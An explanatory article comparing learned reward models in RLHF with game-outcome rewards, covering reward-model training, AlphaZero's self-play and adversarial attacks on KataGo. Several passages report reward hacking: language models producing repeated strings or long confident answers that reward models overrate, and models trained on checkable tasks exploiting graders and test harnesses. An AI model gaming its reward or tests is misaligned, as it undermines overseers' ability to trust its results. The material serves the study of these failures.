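# Exploitability of learned reward models compared with rewards given by game outcomes

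## Rewards, reward models and the comparison with Go

In reinforcement learning, a computer system tries something and receives a number, called a reward. Training then makes behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. The reward can come from a fixed rule, such as the one that decides who won a game of Go. For tasks without such a rule, such as writing a helpful answer, developers often use a neural network, called a reward model, that predicts which answers people would prefer. A system can sometimes get high rewards from a reward model by giving answers that nobody wanted, which is much harder to do when the reward is the result of a game.

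*RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024) illustrates the difference between learned reward models and rewards given by game outcomes with a thought experiment about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players after training on a reward for winning. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, imagined training it as developers train chatbots. People would look at two board positions and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 such choices, the developers would train a network to agree with the average judgement, which Karpathy called a "vibe check", and then train the Go program to reach positions that the network scored highly.

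Karpathy predicted that this would lead nowhere interesting, partly because people's liking for a position is a poor substitute for winning from it. He thought a second problem was much worse. A large network scores every possible position, including those unlike any in its training data, and by chance it gives some bad positions very high scores. Reinforcement learning would quickly train the program to reach those positions. He described the same failure in language models, which after too much training of this kind may answer many prompts with "The the the the" because the scoring network happens to give that string a very high score. Developers can add the string to the network's training data as a bad example, but further training then leads the language model to other bad strings with high scores, so they stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

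The post contains no experiment, and its prediction about Go rests on reasoning and on experience with language models. An early program similar to the imagined one played backgammon. Tesauro (1988), in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, showed a network two alternatives at a time, with an expert's judgement of which was better, and reported much higher performance with much smaller networks. Human preferences can evidently teach a program something about a board game. But Tesauro's network only had to rank the moves open to a player, and no training process searched for positions that it misjudged, so the result bears on Karpathy's first reason but hardly on his second. Tesauro later built TD-Gammon, which learned from the course of whole games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* describes a detailed comparison with training on expert-labelled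 examples as one purpose of the program.

### Policy, reward and true objective

The *policy* is the system in training, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The actions are the legal moves from a board position in Go, and the possible responses to a prompt in a language model. The *true objective* is what the designers want the policy to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy reward* is any reward that stands in for the true objective during training. An *outcome reward* is one that fixed rules compute from how an attempt ended, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

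A small invented case shows how training moves probability towards reward. Suppose that a policy has three possible responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that only the third earns a reward, of 1. The policy holds an internal score for each response, and a higher score means a higher probability. The basic method, the policy gradient, changes each internal score in proportion to

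probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward).

The average reward at the start is 0.1. The third response therefore gets a push of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while the other two get −0.06 and −0.03. With a step size of 10, which is large so that the movement is easy to see, one update raises the probability of the third response from 0.10 to 0.31, and a second raises it to 0.92. Real systems have too many possible responses to list, so developers draw a sample and estimate the same quantity from it.

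This calculation does not depend on the content of the response. If the third response is a run of repeated words that a faulty reward function scores at 1, the policy learns to give it just as fast as it would learn to give a correct answer with the same score.

Developers use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to measure how far training has moved a policy from its starting point. For each response, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. In the example above, the policy is 0.17 nats from its starting point after one update and 1.84 nats after two. The divergence cannot exceed 2.30 nats, the value for a policy that always gives the third response.

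### Best-of-n sampling

A reward can also guide behaviour without any training. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n responses from an unchanged policy, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes this as perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. For WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser, the best of 64 samples outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

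Best-of-n is also convenient for theory, because its KL divergence from the original policy follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Four samples give 0.64 nats and 64 samples give 3.2. OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs typically began to do worse on the true objective at about 10 nats. Reaching that level would take roughly 60,000 samples for every answer, so the method suits only light optimisation.

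In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation pressure between methods. Reinforcement learning increases the divergence much more than best-of-n does for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without changing the reward, while a very small change in the right place can alter behaviour considerably.

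### How developers make a reward model

No rule scores a summary or a joke the way the rules of Go score a finished game. But people can compare two summaries, and comparing is often easier than writing. In Karpathy's example, an average annotator would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick the best of a few candidates. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers therefore collect comparisons, fit a *reward model* to them, and train the policy on the reward model's scores. Lambert's (2025) textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

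Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, two responses and a human choice between them. In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." The annotator picks response A, which names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter blue light more than light of longer wavelengths, over response B, which vaguely mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff".

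To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e to the power r, the score r can be any number, positive or negative, which is what a neural network naturally produces. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p(A) then gives

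P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The network that computes r is typically a language model with one extra layer, which converts its internal state at the end of the response into a single score. Training adjusts the network to minimise the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs in the data.

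Suppose that a partly trained reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability sigmoid(0.8) = 0.69. If the annotator does choose A, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice, here 0.31. Once the difference has grown to 2.4, the predicted probability is 0.92, the loss is 0.09 and the gradient size is 0.08. If the annotator had chosen B at the start, the loss would have been 1.17, and a gradient of size 0.69 would have moved the scores in the opposite direction.

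The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the annotator's choice as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so a single score has no meaning on its own. A win in Go is a fact about a finished game, whereas a high score from a reward model is a prediction that people would choose the response over one with a lower score.

The formula also assumes that one number can represent what people want. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, another part of Lambert's course, the conditions for this mostly fail in practice, because annotators' preferences drift during the work, depend on the question's framing, and combine several qualities. Preferences can also be circular. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can match all three choices.

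With the reward model finished, the developers train the policy to maximise

average of r − β × KL divergence from the starting policy.

The number β sets how strongly the KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Lambert observes that the reward model here acts as the environment, supplying the reward that in Go comes from the game. The reward model approximates the annotators' choices, and those choices approximate the true objective. Karpathy's two reasons correspond to the gaps in these two approximations. The network may misjudge what people like, and people may like the wrong positions. More careful annotators would narrow only the gap between the choices and the true objective.

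AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, learned Go, chess and shogi by *self-play* (training on games against itself). It also has a *value network*, which scores a position by estimating the final outcome of the game. Unlike a reward model, this network is continually corrected by the results of finished games, and the reward remains the result of the game.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

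*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward through behaviour that fails or harms the true objective. The repeated "the" is a crude example. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert describes a subtler one, in which a model learns to write long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful than before. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while the true objective falls. Early in training the two usually improve together, which is why RLHF is useful at all.

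Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimised policy does get better at obtaining reward, on new prompts as well as old ones. But the reward is a faulty measure of quality, so a developer who watches only the reward will see no sign of a problem.

A reward is an *exploitable reward* if training could reach a policy that hacks it. In game theory, a player is an *exploitable player* if a best-responding opponent can do better against it than the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. A Go program can therefore be an exploitable player even when its reward is not exploitable.

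### Rewards from programs

Karpathy wrote in his post that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning on "actual" rewards for a language model in an open domain and at scale. That changed soon afterwards, at least for mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to succeed with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), according to the RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*. In RLVR, a program checks each answer and returns a positive reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. Many developers of such models also dropped the KL penalty, partly because the new reward was less prone to overoptimisation.

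A *verifier* is a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer, and a *false positive* is a wrong answer that it accepts. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Using one makes the reward depend again on a learned network that can make mistakes. Programs can fail too, and Lambert reports that models trained on checkable tasks now exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

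Karpathy treated the reward in Go as "impossible to game" and the reward model as easy to game, and said almost nothing about cases in between. His comparison raises three questions. Why is a reward computed from the outcome of a game hard to exploit, even though Go programs can have serious weaknesses? How do learned rewards fail under optimisation, how badly, and how much can better design help? If the difference is as large as he supposed, does it determine which other domains can progress as Go and chess did?

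## Why a reward fixed by a game's outcome is hard to exploit

### The AlphaZero training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and no examples of human play. A separate copy learned each game. Training starts from a neural network with random weights, written θ. The network takes a board position s and returns

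(p, v) = f(s),

where p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the value network's estimate of the result for the player whose turn it is, a number between −1 and 1.

To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network values that position, and the search includes the result in a running average for every move along the line, changing the sign for the opponent's moves. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, a proposal to modify this search, sets out the standard rule. At each position, a simulation takes the move with the highest

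Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value found so far after the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. n is the number of earlier simulations through the move, and N is the total for all moves in the position. C sets how much the search explores.

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, with network probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and C is 1. Of 16 simulations, 12 have gone through A with an average value of 0.1, and 4 through B with an average of 0.3. Move A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 4/13 = 0.32 and move B scores 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 0.54, so the next simulation takes B. If it reaches a position that the network evaluates at −0.9, B's average drops to 0.06 and its score to 0.27, so the following simulation takes A. A simulation that reaches the end of the game gets its value from the rules instead of the network.

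AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. If 600 of them go through A, the search returns the probabilities π = (0.75, 0.25), and AlphaZero draws its move from these. It then searches for the other side with the same network, and so on until the game ends. The rules score the final position as z = −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Every position from the game becomes a training example, with z counted from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training adjusts θ to reduce

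l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The squared difference (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those from the search, so in the example training raises the probability of A from 0.7 towards 0.75. The last term, with a small constant c, discourages large weights. The improved network then plays new games against itself to produce the next examples.

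### Results in 2017

Each copy of AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, to generate games and 64 to train the network. They compared AlphaZero with Stockfish and Elmo, the champion programs in computer chess and shogi, and with earlier versions of AlphaGo.

| Game | Program overtaken during training | Time and steps to overtake it | Full training | Self-play games | 100-game match (wins–draws–losses) |
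|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours, 300,000 steps | 9 hours | 44 million | 28–72–0 against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours, 110,000 steps | 12 hours | 24 million | 90–2–8 against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours, 165,000 steps | 34 hours | 21 million | 60–0–40 against AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's 60–40 score in Go was against a version of AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor, that had trained for three days. DeepMind had trained the strongest AlphaGo Zero for much longer, so the score does not compare AlphaZero with the best Go program of the time. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero depended heavily on good estimates for the few positions it examined.

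Chess engines have continued to improve since then. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero inspired the use of neural networks to evaluate positions in most contemporary engines, including Stockfish.

### Five properties of the reward

Five separate properties make z hard to exploit. A reward can have some of them and lack others.

The outcome of the game is the objective itself, not an estimate of it. If a chess program instead earned a point for every piece it captured, a simple rule would compute its reward exactly, but the program could learn to capture pieces even when doing so got it checkmated. AlphaZero has no such incentive. In *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, says that AlphaZero often gives up a lot of material for a long-term advantage, in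 a way that can shock chess players. A reward for material would have discouraged this. But if the designers wanted entertaining or instructive games, winning would be a proxy too.

The rules also determine the outcome without error. Unlike a reward model, the scoring rule in Go is as reliable for a bizarre final position as for an ordinary one, so no amount of search will find a lost position that the rules count as won.

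The 2017 training runs' only departure from the rules was that Silver and colleagues stopped very long chess and shogi games and counted them as draws. A player in a lost position could therefore in principle turn −1 into 0 by holding out until the limit. A later set-up, described in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), also departed from the rules by letting the program resign in 80% of self-play games once its expected score fell to 5% or less, a value of −0.9. The label for a resigned game comes from the value network's own low estimate. The other 20% of games continued to the end.

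A short calculation suggests that the completed games expose large errors in the network's values but can miss smaller ones. Suppose the network values a position at −0.95, when full games from it would average 0. If 80% of games from that position end in resignation, scored as −1, and the rest are completed, the mean label is −0.8. Training then raises the value above the resignation threshold of −0.9, and the resignations stop. If full games would average −0.6, however, the mean label is −0.92, so the program keeps resigning a position that is bad but not hopeless, and the labels from resigned games remain slightly inexact.

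If the game software has no bugs, a program can affect the result only by making legal moves. AlphaZero's chess network has outputs for 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero. It cannot move twice or change the recorded score. Even with a perfect scoring rule, a system that could edit the file containing the result could get the reward without playing well. A language model trained with a reward model has a much more direct route to its reward, since the text it writes is the reward model's input, and any string of words might raise the score.

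An opponent of equal strength punishes unsound play. Google DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero learned from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself". Suppose a bad sacrifice wins games because the opponent, which is the same network, overlooks the correct reply. When the search on the opponent's side finds that reply, the opponent wins, and training makes the reply more likely in later games, so the sacrifice stops working.

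Self-play also prevents the reward from inflating. Each game gives +1 to one side and −1 to the other, or 0 to both, so the average over the two sides stays at 0 throughout training. Developers therefore have to measure progress in other ways, such as matches against older versions. The average score from a reward model is not fixed like this, so training can raise it.

The protection depends on how well the opponent plays, and a weakness that both sides share can go unpunished. Training against an equal also prepares a program for only one kind of opponent. Joshi tested an AlphaZero-style program at queen odds, a form of chess in which the stronger side starts without its queen. With the standard search, the program won 35% of games against a fixed opponent when examining 800 positions a move, but only 25% when examining 20,000. Joshi attributes the drop to the search's assumption that the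 opponent will reply as well as the program would. Proof search modelled on AlphaZero usually has no opponent, so it lacks this protection.

Finally, a developer can generate as many new, exact labels as computing time allows. Forty-four million chess games in nine hours is about 1,400 finished games a second, and nobody had to judge any of them. Karpathy's imagined reward model for Go, by contrast, had 100,000 human comparisons in total.

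These labels also describe the positions that the current network reaches. In the training runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program drew its examples from the latest million positions and switched to a newer network for self-play every 1,000 steps. If training changed the style of play, labels for the new style soon followed. A fixed set of human comparisons covers only the kinds of response that people were shown.

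Exact rules would be of little use if winning were not the aim, and neither the rules nor the aim would help if the program could alter the score. A strong opponent and a large supply of games largely determine how good the network's estimates become, but they do not make the outcome z any more correct.

### The value network as a learned model

AlphaZero also optimises against a learned model, which is an objection to the claim that its reward is hard to exploit. For every move in training it runs 800 simulations, most of which end with an estimate from the value network. In the loss function, the game's outcome z is compared only with the network's estimate v, while the move probabilities are trained on the search results. Apart from simulations that reach the end of a game, the outcome therefore influences the choice of moves only through the value network. A search for positions with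 high values should then find positions that the network overrates, just as training a language model finds strings that a reward model overrates.

David Silver used the word "delusions" for persistent errors in AlphaGo's evaluation that led it to make mistakes. Such errors have different consequences in AlphaZero than in a system with a fixed reward model.

Suppose that the network values a position at 0.9 for White, and that White wins 60 and loses 40 of the next 100 self-play games from it. The mean outcome is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. With v at 0.9, the average of (z − v)² is

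0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (−1 − 0.9)² = 1.45.

With v at 0.2, the average is 0.96, the lowest possible for these results. The slope at 0.9 is 2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 1.4, so gradient descent lowers v. If each update changed v directly, with a step size of 0.1, v would fall from 0.9 to 0.76, 0.65, 0.56 and then 0.49. In reality, an update changes weights that all positions share, so it also changes the values of similar positions.

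Now suppose White could have chosen another position, which the network correctly values at 0.5. At first, AlphaZero's search leads White to the position with the inflated value, which produces the games that correct the error. After four updates, the inflated value has fallen below 0.5, and the search leads White to the better position.

A frozen reward model, which developers no longer update, would keep giving the first position a reward of 0.9 no matter how many games White lost from it. Training would make White more likely to reach that position.

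Silver gave some evidence that this kind of correction works in practice. He told Communications of the ACM that his team had collected 100 positions that earlier versions misjudged, and that AlphaZero evaluated all 100 correctly after training. The team tried many remedies, but in the end relied on trial and error to correct its own mistakes. New runs from different random weights corrected the same errors in roughly the same order. This is a developer's account in an interview, without published measurements, and the team already knew about the 100 positions. It shows that self-play can remove known errors, but gives little indication of how many unknown errors remain.

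A final result is a correct record of a game but a noisy label for any one position in it, because it also depends on every later move. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compares such labels with training targets computed by looking only one move ahead. For each position, the network values the positions after each legal move, and the value of the best move becomes the target. This method uses the actual result only when a move ends the game.

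Boige and colleagues tested the one-step method on Connect Four and a small version of Hex, a game about connecting opposite edges of a board, using exact solvers to find the true value of each test position. The method's network learns mostly from its own estimates, which might make it easier to mislead, but it trained stably in all 20 runs on each game. Its values were also more accurate than those of their AlphaZero program, even when AlphaZero ran 512 simulations a move. When they put the more accurate values into AlphaZero's search and changed nothing else, the search made fewer errors. It had evidently been compensating for some of the inaccuracy in AlphaZero's values.

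A correct score at the end of a game may therefore be enough to correct errors in earlier positions, without a label from a complete game for each one, because the score can spread backwards one move at a time. Suppose a player can win immediately. The target for that position becomes 1, whatever the network estimated before, and the position one move earlier is then scored lower for the opponent who allowed the win. A frozen reward model can't be corrected this way because it has no final position where the true result is supplied.

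Boige and colleagues also hypothesize that alternating turns may help. An overestimate for one player is an underestimate for the other, so errors may change sign from move to move instead of accumulating. They did not test their method on chess or full-sized Go. For Othello and small-board Go, they had no exact solver and could only measure playing strength, which improved when an existing program used the new values in its search.

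### Errors that remain after self-play

A game's result corrects AlphaZero's estimate of a position only if the game passes through that position or one like it. If AlphaZero overrates a position for White, White will try to reach it, and the results will correct the mistake. If AlphaZero underrates a position for White, White will avoid it, and few games will correct the estimate. Black would welcome the position, which looks better for Black than it is, but White can often prevent it. AlphaZero adds random noise to its search and varies its moves, so it reaches some positions it would otherwise avoid, but only a tiny fraction of those possible in chess or Go.

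Joshi argues that standard self-play rarely produces the positions that are hardest for a network to evaluate. His modified search keeps considering replies that look good for the opponent at first, even if a longer search shows them to be mistakes. This leads the games towards positions where quick and thorough evaluations differ. From a quick scan of the games, Joshi estimated that interesting positions appeared 20 to 30 times as often, but he did not measure this. He also projects large savings in training cost.

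Zahavy and colleagues demonstrated the problem more clearly. They trained AlphaZero on chess in the usual way and tested it on two sets of puzzles, the Penrose set and the Challenge set, that people had collected or composed to confuse computers. The Penrose set includes fortresses, in which the side with fewer pieces cannot be dislodged. With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved 3.64% of the Penrose set and 11.76% of the Challenge set.

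The researchers then started some self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving AlphaZero the solutions. It solved 96.23% of the Penrose set and 76.47% of the Challenge set. The rules and the reward had not changed, so the original failure came from a lack of experience with such positions. The improvement did not generalize far. After training on a random part of the Penrose set, AlphaZero solved 88.24% of the remainder, but after training on one Penrose position it solved only 11.76% when tested on another. These puzzles are unlikely to arise in ordinary games, and a program can score low on them and still play very well. But a determined opponent can look for unfamiliar positions, and people have beaten superhuman Go programs this way.

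Search can also go wrong within a single move, before any game result is available to correct it. In the original Penrose position, White draws by moving the king to a neighbouring white square and loses with any other move. AlphaZero's value network predicted a win for White, and the search changed this to a loss, which was also wrong. In another position from the set, the search corrected a predicted win to a draw. More simulations can therefore correct the value network's error or replace it with a different error.

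Silver and colleagues explain why such errors usually have a limited effect. AlphaZero's search averages the values of many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The search in traditional chess programs takes the best value for each player in turn, and can pass the largest error back to the current move. Suppose a search evaluates 400 positions and the network's errors are independent, with a typical size of 0.3. The error in the average value will typically be 0.3/√400 = 0.015. If the search instead took the highest value among 400 equally good positions, it would usually pick one that the network overrated by about 0.9.

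Averaging does not cancel errors that share a cause. If the network does not recognise a fortress, it may overrate every position in which the fortress stands. If it overrates all 400 positions by 0.3, their average is also 0.3 too high. AlphaZero also runs more simulations through moves with high averages, so its sample contains a disproportionate number of positions that the network overrates.

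Even for positions that games do reach, a correct outcome can be misleading, because z is the result of a game between two imperfect players. White may lose from a winning position by making a mistake later. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves with those of exact solvers. In 60 self-play games of Connect Four, AlphaZero chose a best move 78.5% of the time and made at least one mistake in every game. Choosing a slower win counted as a mistake if a faster one existed, but AlphaZero also gave away winning positions.

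Kong and colleagues also studied Chomp, in which players take turns removing squares from a grid and the player who takes the corner square loses. On a 10 × 11 board, AlphaZero found a winning move in only 47.4% of the positions that had one, and its first move was a mistake in every game. They then trained it with an extra term in the loss function that favoured the solver's moves. It played all 60 games on that board without a mistake, although in Connect Four the same change raised the share of best moves only to 84.9%. Before this change, self-play with an exact reward had left AlphaZero well short of perfect play in both games. This was a failure to learn from the reward rather than reward hacking, because AlphaZero gained no illegitimate wins.

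The value network stops changing when training ends, so in a match AlphaZero's search optimises against a frozen model. An opponent that finds a position the network misjudges can return to it in game after game, but under the rules those games still count as losses for AlphaZero.

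## Cases in which a game reward seems to be exploited

People have beaten Go programs that play far better than any professional, and a program in a boat-racing game has outscored human players without finishing the race. Both look like counterexamples to the claim that game outcomes are hard to exploit as rewards. Whether they are depends on what failed: the player, the scoring rule, the choice of what to reward, or the boundary that should let a program affect the result only through its moves.

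### Exploitability in game theory

A *best response* to a player is the strategy that does best against that player in particular. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use it to define how exploitable a player is in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other side's loss:

exploitability = average over both sides of (value of the game − the player's expected result against a best response).

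In rock-paper-scissors, the value of the game (the result of perfect play) is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins 50% of the rounds, draws 25% and loses 25%, for an average score of 0.25 a round. No other reply does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, and one who chooses all three equally often has an exploitability of 0.

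Nobody knows the value of Go, but its value for one side is the negative of its value for the other, so the two average to zero. Exploitability is therefore the average result of a best response that plays each side equally often.

Exploitability is a poor measure of how well a program usually plays. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They therefore suggest looking at how much training an opponent needs to learn the exploit.

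Nobody can compute an exact best response in large games, so researchers train an opponent against a frozen copy of the player. The opponent's results give a lower bound on the player's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues checked this method on two small games, Leduc poker and liar's dice, where they could compute exploitability exactly. Their trained opponents achieved between 86% and nearly 100% of the exact value.

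*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the same idea to Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Opponents won about 1.0 unit a game on average against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but about 0.25 against much later versions. Longer self-play evidently made Solly harder to exploit, but it could still be exploited.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent of this kind against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers could run its network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo did not change during the attack.

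The attacking program learned from the results of finished games, as AlphaZero does, but it trained against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from the positions where it had to move. Its search used KataGo's own network to choose KataGo's replies, so it favoured moves that work against KataGo, even if they would fail against other opponents. A network with random weights would have lost every game to the full program, so training began against an early version of KataGo. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, the researchers switched to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

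This training produced the *cyclic attack*, a strategy that relies on KataGo misjudging captures. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker sets up a small group, lures KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's value network treats the ring as safe. In the games KataGo lost, its predicted chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

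Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) against KataGo with 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. If the attacker played both colours equally often, KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.91, out of a maximum of 1.

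More search helped KataGo, but a search that averages many estimates can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them share. At ten million simulations a move, which would take over an hour a move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations, each the last point at which it could still have won. Given a billion simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

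The attacker is otherwise a poor player. One researcher, a Go novice, beat it, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo beats professionals, so an attacker that loses to novices can't have beaten it by playing better Go. Another researcher, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The strategy also worked when the bot started with nine extra stones.

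### Defences since 2022

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, without changing the reward. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 of its test games against a KataGo that ran only 32 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it started winning again.

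Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. For one, they trained a copy of KataGo and an attacker in alternation for nine rounds. KataGo's convolutional network works from small neighbourhoods and might therefore miss a large ring, so for the other they built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. New attackers beat all of these programs.

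| Defending program | Attack | Simulations a move | Attacker's wins | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 95.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attack | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
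| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did make attacks require more computation or succeed less often. According to *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's summary of this work, the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker against the program from the nine rounds of training, using less than 5% of the computation used to train that program. The attacker won 81% of games when the program ran 512 simulations, but only 4% when it ran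 4,096.

The gift attack was a new discovery. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and then can't make the recapture it needs because the *superko* rule forbids a move that repeats an earlier position. KataGo's developer, commenting on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, reported that changing the superko rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule matters in far fewer than one position in a thousand, and the network had apparently learned to ignore it. The game software always applied the rule correctly.

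The same developer attributes the cyclic weakness to a lack of examples. Rings are rare in self-play, and they come in an enormous number of variants, with different sizes, stones inside them and groups around them. What KataGo learns about one variant carries over poorly to others, and an attacker only has to find one that KataGo misjudges. AlphaZero had a similar difficulty with chess puzzles, where training on one position did little to improve its play on another.

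Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a different network design. The original attacker played 720 games against each network, starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against a convolutional network and 23.91% against one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested performed much better against old attackers than against new ones.

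Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. Tseng and colleagues had suspected that self-play caused the weakness, since their results with a transformer had ruled out the convolutional design. But if a network trained without self-play also loses most of these games, self-play can't be the whole explanation. Rings are presumably rare in human games too.

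All these experiments exposed weaknesses in the player rather than in the reward. A successful attack counts as a loss for KataGo, and once such games were included in its training, KataGo learned from the same reward to resist the attacks it had encountered there.

KataGo's value network would have made a poor reward model, though. If a developer froze it, stopped each game before the end, and used the predicted chance of winning as the reward, a program could receive more than 0.99 for a position in which it was about to lose its ring and the game. A program trained on this reward could learn to lose, even though the network evaluates positions far better than the people in Karpathy's thought experiment would.

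### Training against weak players

An outcome reward can also produce a program that seems to cheat its opponents. Suppose a developer trains an AlphaZero-style program only on games against hired people, most of them beginners, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In some position, the program can play a sound move, which wins 80% of the time against these people, or set an unsound trap, which wins 90% of the time and loses when the opponent finds the correct reply. The average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the sound move and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the trap, so the program learns to set the trap. Against experts who find the reply 95% of the time, the trap's average reward would be −0.9.

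The program exploits its opponents, but its reward is still accurate because it does win those games. Training has succeeded if the developer wanted a program that beats beginners. If the developer wanted the best possible play, winning against beginners was a proxy for it, and the developer chose the wrong opponents.

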